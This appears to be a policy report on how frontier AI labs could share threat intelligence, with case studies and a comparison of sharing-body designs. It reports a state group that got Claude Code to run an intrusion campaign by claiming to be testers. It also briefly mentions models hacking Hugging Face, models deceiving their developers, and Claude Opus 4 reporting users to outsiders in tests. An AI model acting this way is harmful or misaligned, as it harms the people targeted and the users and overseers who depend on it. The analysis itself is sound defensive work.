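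OpenAI and Anthropic are below SL4. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put them at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026). Anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put frontier developers at roughly the same level a few months earlier.

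The security standard Anthropic used in 2025 excluded the hardest attacks. It covered state programs only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, as passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show. The company has since taken some steps toward SL4. It lets only approved programs run on certain systems, and it limits how quickly data can leave its network, which gives staff more time to notice someone copying a very large file.

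SL5 is further off. A task force that includes Thiergart and colleagues wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and some of the work, such as building secure facilities and adding new features to chips, takes years. Until then, a determined state could probably get past the best-known labs' own defenses, so those labs have good reason to want outside help.

### Why indicators expire and techniques last

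In 2020, Russian intelligence hackers hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. Every customer who installed the update got the same back door, but the hackers added further tools for the victims they cared about. Microsoft found that these tools used different file names, folders and internet addresses on each machine, so one victim could not have found them by searching for the indicators seen at another.

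Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that has broken into American infrastructure, leaves even less evidence to share. Its hackers log in with stolen passwords and use administrative programs already on the victim's computers, so there may be no malicious file for other companies to scan for. They also route their connections through hacked routers in homes and small offices. By the time an alert lists one router's address, the hackers may have moved to another, and a company that blocks the address may be blocking a real customer.

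Attackers find it much harder to change their methods than their internet addresses, because a new method may require different software, training and tests against the target's defenses. The SolarWinds hackers forged the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, which gave them access to email and cloud accounts. In December 2020 the NSA explained how to detect that kind of abuse, and the advice still applied after the hackers had replaced every address they used. Likewise, US agencies described Volt Typhoon's use of tools already built into its targets' systems in May 2023 and were still describing it nine months later.

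Descriptions of techniques, however, are less precise than indicators. A system administrator runs many of the same commands as a Volt Typhoon hacker. To tell them apart, a company needs detailed logs and someone who knows what its administrators normally do.

### Whether a warning would stop each kind of attack

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a lab's algorithmic secrets, and most of these methods also work for stealing weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to seduction and armed break-ins. Five groups of methods cover most of what a state attacker would try.

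A warning about phishing would sometimes work, as it might have against SweetSpecter's fake support request in 2024. But a state attacker can write a new message for each lab, and language models have made that easy. Stolen passwords are harder to warn about because an attacker who logs in with one may look like the employee it belongs to. Physical security keys, which employees must plug in or touch to log in, block most of these attacks even without a warning.

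Labs would benefit most from warnings about a compromised supplier. They rely on the same few cloud companies and the same free software, as well as on outside contractors, and an attacker can't easily change the method for each customer. In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had broken into its network, traced the break-in to the SolarWinds update and told the public. About 18,000 organizations had installed the update, and the hackers had gone further into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The warning came about nine months after the first infected updates, too late to prevent those break-ins, but it let victims look for the hackers and end many of the intrusions. After the Mythos Preview incident, a lab that knew how the group had used the contractor's access could have checked its own contractors' accounts that day.

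Labs can usefully warn each other about an unknown software flaw once somebody has found it. If one lab catches an attacker using a flaw in a common remote-access product, others can disconnect the product while its maker writes a patch. But victims rarely catch attacks that use unknown flaws, and a well-funded state may hold several and use a different one on each lab. Delay has also become more dangerous. The time between a flaw's discovery and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

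Warnings would rarely stop an insider. A spy recruited at one lab has usually done nothing at another, so there is nothing to report until it is too late. Labs could still share the methods insiders use. US prosecutors said Linwei Ding, the Google engineer charged in 2024 with stealing AI secrets, pasted confidential material into a notes app on his laptop and turned the notes into PDF files to avoid detection. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Another lab could write a rule to detect that behavior without accusing anybody. Insiders deserve particular attention because participants in RAND's 2026 workshop consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to algorithmic secrets.

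Warnings from other labs are least useful against attacks on hardware. A spy might tamper with a chip before delivery, enter a data center or pick up electronic signals that equipment gives off. A lab that found a tampered component could warn others that bought from the same supplier, but few labs could find one. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, so even a lab that had been warned would be using chips that weren't designed to resist them.

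The draft SL5 standard relies on measures that work even against unknown attackers. Labs would keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, and a physical limit on bandwidth would make it impractical to copy the weights out even if other defenses failed. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations contributed to the draft, which is also a form of sharing. The resulting measures remain useful when an attacker changes tools.

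### The chance of saving a second victim

Suppose a state group attacks one lab and later goes after another. If the first lab is willing to share what it finds, the chance that its warning saves the second lab is roughly:

P(saved) = D × R × T × A

D is the chance that the first lab detects the attack. R is the chance that the attacker reuses the method in a form the warning would help someone recognize. T is the chance that the warning arrives before the second attack succeeds, and A is the chance that the second lab acts on the warning well enough to stop the attack. Each chance assumes that the earlier events happened.

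The numbers below are rough judgments, not measurements. For a state attacker, T is the 25 percent estimated earlier for intrusions still under investigation.

| | Criminal, indicators shared | State attacker, indicators shared | State attacker, techniques shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lab detects (D) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Attacker reuses the method (R) | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Warning arrives first (T) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
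| Second lab acts (A) | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Second lab saved | 19% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

With these numbers, sharing saves the second lab from a criminal about one time in five. It saves the lab from a state attacker about one time in 250 if the warning contains only indicators, and about one time in 67 if it describes techniques. A warning that describes techniques helps more even though the second lab is less likely to use it successfully.

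A sharing body mainly influences T and A. If every warning about techniques arrived in time and every lab acted on it perfectly, the chance of saving the second lab from a state attacker would be only 12 percent, because the first lab usually doesn't notice the attack. Doubling the detection rate would double that limit. A lab might therefore do more for the other labs by spending $10 million on its own monitoring than on a faster alert system.

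Even a 1.5 percent chance of preventing a theft may be worth paying for. If the theft of a model's weights would do $10 billion of damage (an invented figure), that chance is worth $150 million, far more than a few analysts cost. But expecting a warning is not a good reason for a lab to spend less on its own defenses.

### Programs that add secret intelligence

Two older federal programs have tried to improve these odds by combining companies' data with what intelligence agencies know.

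Each electric utility in the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) installs a device at the edge of its network that sends traffic data to analysts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The analysts compare the data with classified information about foreign hackers and send back alerts through the electricity sector's ISAC, which manages the program. The Energy Department shares the cost with the participants, which it says supply about three-quarters of American electricity customers.

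CRISP addresses the low detection rate directly. Data reaches its analysts automatically, and they can find attacks that a utility's own staff missed. They can also search older data when they learn of a new threat. CRISP's weakness is that its devices watch traffic entering and leaving the network, where a hacker who logs in with a valid password through a router in an American home may look like an employee working from home. Neither the Energy Department nor the ISAC appears to have published how many intrusions CRISP has stopped, so the improvement cannot be quantified.

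The Pentagon runs a voluntary program in which defense contractors report attacks. Its Cyber Crime Center analyzes the reports, removes the victims' names and sends out warnings that draw on government intelligence. In a related pilot in 2011, the NSA supplied signatures of foreign attacks to screen contractors' internet traffic. Of the 52 cases of malicious activity detected during the pilot, only two came from NSA data that the companies didn't already have, according to a Carnegie Mellon University evaluation reported by the Washington Post in January 2012.

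Two out of 52 is about 4 percent. The contractors in the pilot were large companies with good security teams, much like frontier labs, and a smaller company would probably have learned more. The count also doesn't measure how serious the two cases were, and either could have justified the effort if it involved plans for a weapon. The Pentagon later expanded the program. Still, the result is reason to doubt that secret intelligence would transform a lab's defenses, especially if it came as a list of signatures.

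Labs may get more from intelligence about what foreign governments are after and which employees or suppliers they might approach. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities will otherwise stay behind "highly classified walls". She also thinks little trust remains between the government and the labs after officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos in June 2026. A lab that distrusts the government might accept a classified briefing but refuse to let government analysts watch its network traffic, even though that monitoring is the part of CRISP most likely to find an attack.

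### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The two best-documented Chinese campaigns against American infrastructure show how late warnings about state attackers can be.

Microsoft and Western intelligence agencies exposed Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023, about two years after the earliest activity they knew of at the time. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war.

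One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The FBI called its general manager in November 2023 to say that hackers might be in its network. The security company Dragos later concluded that they had been there for more than 300 days. By the time of the call, the hackers' techniques had been public for six months, but the utility hadn't found the intrusion. It needed someone to tell it that it had been breached, and then experts to help remove the hackers. A frontier lab has far more security staff and would make better use of a public description of an attacker's techniques, but a general alert to every lab may still help less than a direct warning to the lab that has been breached.

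Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected call records and some private communications. The public learned of the campaign in the fall of 2024, and the FBI later traced it back to at least 2019 and counted about 200 American victims. Five years passed without the campaign becoming public, even though the telecommunications industry was unusually well prepared to share threat information. It had had an ISAC since 2000, as well as large security teams and close ties to the government.

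Slow detection wasn't the only problem. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries reported that Salt Typhoon had been very successful using publicly known flaws and that they had not seen it use unknown ones. Cisco had published a fix for one of the flaws in 2018, so a faster warning would not have helped companies that still hadn't installed it. For those companies, the term that failed in the calculation was A.

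### Attacks run by AI

The labs sometimes detect state attackers because the attackers are their customers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, while people made a few key decisions in each attack. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

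Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closed the accounts, informed the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November. One lab could see an operation against 30 targets, most of which would have seen only their own part of it. No victim had to detect the attack first, which removes the biggest obstacle in the calculation.

The case also showed two limits. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, so an organization could lose data long before a ten-day investigation ended. Security researchers also complained that the report gave other defenders no indicators. The hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so a list of files might not have helped much, but addresses or account patterns could have helped another lab check whether the group was using its model too.

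By September 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individual attackers. If that is right, the table's estimates for criminals are too optimistic. A gang that can get a model to rewrite its malware for every victim will reuse fewer files and addresses, so R for its indicators will fall from 80 percent toward the state attacker's 10 percent. Labs would still have an advantage when the attacker uses their models, but not when it runs an open model on its own computers.

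### Espionage against the labs

Few cases of spying on AI labs are public. The first known break-in at OpenAI shows that a victim may detect an attack and not warn anyone publicly. In 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. OpenAI did not disclose the break-in because the hacker had taken no customer data, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relayed a New York Times report. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was a private individual. A private warning could still have helped other labs, because they couldn't know who might try the same thing next.

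The most detailed recent case involves a suspected insider. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and the company's dealings with the government. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on October 9. Security cameras had shown him near the room, which he was not authorized to use.

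Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had Saudi government backing (Deccan Chronicle, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026), and that Alfozan photographed confidential files and uploaded others to Dropbox (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). In late November he was free on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

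If OpenAI had privately told the other labs about the device on the day it found it, they could have checked the televisions in their own meeting rooms within hours and with little effort. The public learned of it only on October 13. Investigators may have wanted silence until they made an arrest, and there is no public record of whether OpenAI told other labs sooner. Meta, a Forum member, may have had a particular interest in the case because Alfozan worked there before joining OpenAI, although nothing public suggests that he did anything wrong at Meta.

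On October 16, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and urged companies and agencies to stay vigilant. EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026) noted that prosecutors had charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, not espionage. Clayton's remarks confirmed that the government takes the threat seriously, but they didn't describe any signs of an attack that a security team could look for, and any such details would have had to reach the labs privately.

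Constantin reports that labs have also gained expertise of their own by hiring from American intelligence agencies, including the CIA in OpenAI's case. Former officers know how foreign intelligence services recruit people and can train staff to recognize recruitment attempts. But they can't legally share secrets from their old jobs, and their knowledge of current operations becomes outdated.

### Campaigns that no single victim can see

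In the calculation, each warning comes from one lab that has understood what happened to it. This undervalues sharing, because several organizations together can sometimes recognize an attack that none would have recognized alone.

Suppose each lab has a one in ten chance in any month of seeing a certain unusual login, in which a contractor's account connects at night through a home router. A security team would be right to give it a low priority. If the logins are unrelated, the chance that three given labs all see one in the same month is one in 1,000. The real chance would be higher, because a change in a common product could produce the same pattern at all three labs. But three teams that compared notes would still have good reason to investigate. Some labs already compare notes on distillation campaigns for the same reason.

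Threat sharing has worked against state attackers. In June 2023, analysts at the State Department noticed odd access to its email and told Microsoft. The company, which alone could see the rest of the campaign, found that Chinese hackers had used a stolen signing key to enter mailboxes at 22 organizations. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency had also found Salt Typhoon on federal networks before anyone connected the group to the attacks on telecommunications companies. That discovery, together with tips from industry, helped investigators obtain copies of servers the hackers had rented and uncover the larger operation.

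More victims also mean more chances to detect the attacker. If a state group attacks five labs before a sixth, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Replacing 20 percent with 67 percent in the table's last column raises the sixth lab's chance of being saved from 1.5 to about 5 percent. The real gain would be smaller if the labs use similar security products, because a method that evades one product may evade them all. It would also be smaller if the group attacked all six labs at once, which a state might do if it expected them to share warnings. But the 5 percent leaves out attacks that labs discover only by combining their observations, and it counts a lab as saved only if it escapes entirely. The email hackers' other victims, for example, had already lost messages by the time Microsoft found them, but they could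 stop losing more.

To get this benefit, labs would have to share information that most companies keep to themselves, such as suspicious logins that may be innocent, strange behavior by a supplier, or inconsistencies in a job applicant's story. Most of these reports would turn out to be false alarms. A center that accepted only confirmed incidents would receive fewer of them, but it would usually learn about a state attacker only after the attacker had gotten what it wanted.

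## Competing designs for a sharing body

Labs will share tentative suspicions only with a body they trust. The six proposed designs with serious backers differ mainly in who would run that body and what it could do with labs' reports.

### A new AI-ISAC

In 2024, before the Action Plan, a bipartisan Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer suggested that an AI information sharing and analysis center might be appropriate. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes such a center as linking AI companies and national security agencies more fully than existing groups do.

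CNAS (2025) argues that AI companies know little about what infrastructure operators need and have little experience working with government. A shared center would let them build relationships with both before an emergency. The legal form is also flexible, so Homeland Security could start with infrastructure operators and add other members later.

But the center would open without a track record, and its members already have other places to share information. The labs have the Frontier Model Forum, and most operators have their own ISACs. Some operators have also lost faith in the government's willingness and ability to help them. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy helped launch a private group to prepare for a major crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026).

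Supporters can reply that neither the Forum nor the operators' ISACs exist to pass a lab's warning to a power company. That is a good argument for a small relay desk with a current list of contacts, but a weaker one for a full center with its own members, forums and analysts.

### The existing centers

IT-ISAC thinks the government should use the ISACs it already has. Besides AI, attackers use phishing, customized malware and the victim's own software, and no one has set up a separate center for each. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. IT-ISAC says nothing prevents the government from sending any intelligence it has about AI threats to the ISACs today.

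This argument is convincing for attacks made with AI. A water utility needs to know which of its equipment is at risk, and its own ISAC can explain that better than an AI specialist could. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks and distillation, which most ISAC members could do little about and which IT-ISAC's response doesn't discuss. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new center might compete with it for members.

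IT-ISAC already runs special interest groups and could host a closed one for AI labs. The labs would gain its ties to other ISACs without having to set up a new organization, but IT-ISAC would need to hire people who understand how AI models fail.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a pilot with an existing center, the Multi-State ISAC, as part of a $1 billion program of subsidized AI tools, training and support. The program mostly gives defenders better tools, so it offers little evidence of whether a lab would send its warnings to an ISAC.

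OpenAI wants to use existing channels but apparently doesn't think they are enough. In April 2026 its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company wanted to "plug into the structures that government already uses", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's plan also called for a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share threats and deploy urgent fixes, TechInformed reported.

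### An expanded Frontier Model Forum

CSET also suggests giving the Frontier Model Forum a larger role, which fits the Forum's plans to expand. The Forum could save its members work by handling their exchanges and acting as their point of contact with national security agencies. One of RAND's four models for AI security is similar, with companies regulating themselves while the government contributes intelligence, technical expertise and help with standards.

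The Forum's great advantage is that it already has signed legal terms and members who use them, but it isn't accountable to anyone else. A developer outside the group has to ask its competitors for admission, and they may prefer to keep it out. If agencies sent their warnings through the Forum, they would give six large companies an advantage over every smaller one.

The government could cooperate on the condition that the Forum publish its admission rules and yearly figures on sharing, and forward official warnings to developers that don't belong. None of this would be much of a burden. But each new member would be another company that could leak a jailbreak, and closer ties with agencies would make members worry more about what happens to their reports.

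### A fusion center with classified access

Rebecca Hersman's proposal grew out of a dispute over two Anthropic models. Anthropic had judged the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 too hazardous for a normal release, so it gave defenders controlled access through Project Glasswing. On June 12, 2026, the government forced the company to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a jailbreak that worked only in narrow cases. It restored access on June 30, after reaching an agreement with the government.

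Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency now at the research organization GovAI, calls this a "pickup game". The two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. People can test how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. If government and company experts had tested this one together, they might still have disagreed about whether to withdraw the models, but would have had less to argue about.

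Her AI Threat Fusion Center would be a standing body, run jointly by government and companies, where cleared staff from both could exchange secret information and test models on classified computers. Companies would send patterns of suspicious behavior, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about dangerous abilities, and evidence of foreign targeting. They would not send proprietary information or logs that identify users. Officials could not use the material to punish a company, and the center would have no role in law enforcement or foreign intelligence collection.

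Hersman would start with biology. Cyberattacks happen every day, so labs and security companies have plenty of their own data about them. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what is known about who wants such weapons and where they get stuck is secret. A lab that designs a filter without that knowledge has to guess which questions are dangerous. The Pentagon's 2011 pilot raised doubts because NSA data added little to what contractors already knew about hackers. Labs know much less about weapons programs, which partly answers those doubts.

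Clearances are a serious obstacle because they are slow to obtain and limited to US citizens. Many of the people who would have to change a model's safeguards won't have one. Hersman accepts this and proposes a small cleared core, one-time briefings for others, and "tear lines", which are versions of a secret report with the sensitive details removed. A lab might learn that a certain kind of request is dangerous without learning how the government knows.

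Export control law is another problem, because a lab's finding about weapons may be controlled information. Sending it to the wrong person can lead to criminal liability, so the lab's safest course is to tell nobody. A center with clear rules about who may receive such findings would help, but Hersman thinks Congress may have to change the law.

The hardest objection is about trust, because labs would be handing their most worrying findings to the government that had just forced one of them to withdraw its models. Hersman proposes putting the protections in writing and giving companies a share in running the center. That would help, but a later administration could cancel protections that exist only in an executive policy. Labs could rely much more on a statute, but passing one would delay the quick start she wants.

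*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes putting the hub inside the government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would combine classified intelligence with the industry reports that CAISI collects, then send warnings to agencies and companies. This would be easier to set up than a jointly run center, but labs would have no say in how officials used their reports.

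Two other ideas in the memo deal more directly with detection. The NSA would offer labs and data centers voluntary help with finding and analyzing threats, somewhat as CRISP does for electric utilities. Major model and cloud providers would form an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to find and stop AI agents that hack. An agent may run on one company's model and attack from another company's servers, so neither company sees the whole operation.

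### Designation as critical infrastructure

*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the president to make AI an official infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers, data centers, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A lead agency would coordinate its security, and intelligence agencies would assess the risks to it and share what they legally could. One of the paper's authors told Johnson that CISA was the best choice for lead agency because it already manages eight sectors.

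Designated companies can get security software, tailored threat intelligence and help with incidents from the federal government, often for free. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar case for data centers, arguing that because they have no designation, no agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack.

The government has refused such requests before. In 2024, it renewed the list of sectors without adding space or the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI faces threats that other sectors don't, such as the theft of model weights, and that no existing authority can adequately address them.

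That answers the objection about the bioeconomy better than the one about space. The group's own evidence is that banks, power companies and federal agencies all depend on AI, which resembles the reason officials gave for not making space a sector. The space industry has also had an ISAC since 2019 without being designated a sector, so AI companies don't need a designation to start sharing.

Former officials also expect practical problems. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury Departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, said the existing 16 sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned. Having a lead agency doesn't guarantee good analysis. GAO found that Homeland Security's guidance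 for the sectors' AI risk assessments didn't direct agencies to fully measure how likely an attack was or how much harm it could do.

According to Hayden, CISA's director can use ANCHOR-CI, the framework that replaced CIPAC, to add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA may therefore be able to place the main labs in the information technology sector without waiting for a presidential memorandum. That would give the labs a clearer claim to federal help, but not an agency that specialized in their problems.

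### Mandatory incident reporting

The other designs depend at least partly on goodwill. A legal duty to report would also reach developers that prefer not to join any group. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services, as CNAS notes, and New York and the European Union have their own rules. Designation would add a fourth set of rules, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

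| Rule | Security incidents covered | Usual deadline | Recipient | Warning to other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights, if it causes death or injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No duty to warn; yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to warn |
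| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including copied model weights | Five days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to warn |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incidents at covered infrastructure companies | 72 hours | CISA | Yes, when a report reveals an ongoing threat |

California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes the theft of a lab's model weights if nobody is hurt, even when the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The definition does cover thefts that lead to injury, catastrophic harm, some cases in which developers lose control of a model, and models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. These categories suit a public safety law, but they leave out most of what another lab's security team would want to know.

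The European code covers the theft itself, but it is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only one chapter, according to CNAS. That chapter, on safety and security, contains the reporting commitments. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code.

Only CIRCIA sets out a clear way to turn a report into a warning. When a report involves an ongoing threat, CISA must look for indicators that it can anonymize and pass to others who need them. The duty depends on a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing it. The rule it proposed in 2024 would cover most larger companies in any infrastructure sector, so some labs might have to report even if no AI sector is created.

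Members of Congress proposed several frontier AI bills in late 2026, but none had become law by early December. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants legislation on incident reporting for AI systems that automate AI research. CNAS would try voluntary methods first and have the White House's science office prepare a plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case they fail. One possible tool is the Defense Production Act, which has allowed the president to demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require information from AI developers, but President Trump ended that requirement in 2025, and the act's main powers had lapsed when CNAS wrote.

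Even a well-written incident-reporting law would miss intrusions that a lab hasn't noticed. It could also miss dangerous AI abilities discovered in testing, because these may not count as incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* proposes a secure way for people who find such abilities, including company staff and outside testers, to report them to those who could restrict access or prepare defenses.

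OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint for cyber defenders, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, goes beyond reporting. It calls on governments to require developers, the services that host models, and the organizations that use them to secure the systems they control, citing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models as a reason. Labs wouldn't learn what other labs had seen through security requirements, but they could become more likely to notice an attack and be able to act on a warning. Against a state attacker, that matters at least as much as sharing information.

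### How the designs score

The scores below run from 1 (little help) to 5 (the problem is mostly solved) and are judgments based on the record of earlier sharing bodies. Participation means that the main developers would both join and contribute. Flow means that useful information would reach other developers or likely victims in time.

| Design | Participation | Flow | Help against state attackers | Main reason |
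|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI-ISAC | 3 | 2 | 2 | Labs would join but send their best reports elsewhere |
| Existing centers | 2 | 3 | 1 | Good links to operators, little knowledge of models |
| Expanded Forum | 4 | 4 | 2 | Few members with similar problems, but no secret intelligence |
| Fusion center | 2 | 2 | 3 | Valuable intelligence that few people could read |
| Designation under CISA | 3 | 2 | 2 | Some compulsory reports, sent to a weakened agency |
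| Mandatory reporting alone | 4 | 1 | 1 | Wide coverage, but most reports stop at the authority |

No design scores above 3 against state attackers, because none makes labs much better at noticing a skilled intruder. The fusion center comes closest, but its score assumes it would also work on cyber threats after starting with biology. Its participation score could rise to 4 if Congress wrote the protections for companies into law. The Forum's score for flow is the least certain, because it is based on the advantages of a small group and not on published figures.

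### Which designs fit together

Several of these designs serve different purposes, so the government can use more than one. Suppose a lab discovers that a state hacking group entered its network through a contractor that also works for two power companies. The lab could describe the method to other labs through the Forum that afternoon and ask the electricity sector's ISAC to warn the power companies. Its staff with security clearances could ask a fusion center what the government knows about the group. The lab could then file any legally required report within days.

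The drawback is that one security team would have to deal with four organizations during an emergency. A standard incident record would help, because the lab could fill it in once and software could produce a version for each recipient, leaving out details that recipient shouldn't see.

Other combinations would conflict. A full AI-ISAC and an expanded Forum would compete for warnings from the same few specialists, who would probably write for the group they trusted more. An AI-ISAC that only relayed warnings between the Forum and the sector ISACs would avoid this competition. Designation works well with the existing centers because CISA already deals with them, but it would make CISA both a partner in voluntary sharing and the recipient of compulsory reports.

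### Whether mandatory reporting would weaken candor

Reporting deadlines are one way a legal duty could discourage voluntary sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. Under CIRCIA, a company must report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. If a lab tells five competitors on Monday that it may have an intruder, the message could later serve as evidence that the 72 hours began on Monday, so a careful lawyer might tell the security team to wait until it is sure before sharing.

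Fear of liability already makes companies less open, even without a duty to report. CNAS describes a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It also discusses the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that investigated major hacks. During the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, companies became reluctant to share information, and the board had no power to demand it. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025. CNAS wants a successor for AI that could subpoena companies but would also offer them protection from liability.

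A duty that covers everyone can also make honesty less damaging to a lab's reputation. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders in tests, although later tests found similar behavior in competitors' models. A lab that discloses a problem voluntarily can look worse than one that keeps quiet, but it would not stand out if every lab had to disclose the same kind of problem.

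Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. American airlines and pilots must report accidents to the government, but since 1976 pilots have also been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect because labs risk lawsuits and losing secrets to competitors, while a pilot risks a license. Still, mandatory reporting hasn't stopped pilots from volunteering information to a separate body that protects them.

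The effect on labs would therefore depend on how Congress wrote the law. A duty to report only confirmed weight theft, serious break-ins and models that attack outside systems has perhaps a one-in-five chance of noticeably reducing voluntary sharing. If the duty also covered suspicions, near misses and every successful jailbreak, the chance would probably be above one in two. Congress could lower both chances by specifying that a warning to other labs does not trigger the reporting deadline or count as an admission, and by keeping regulators out of the body that receives the warning.
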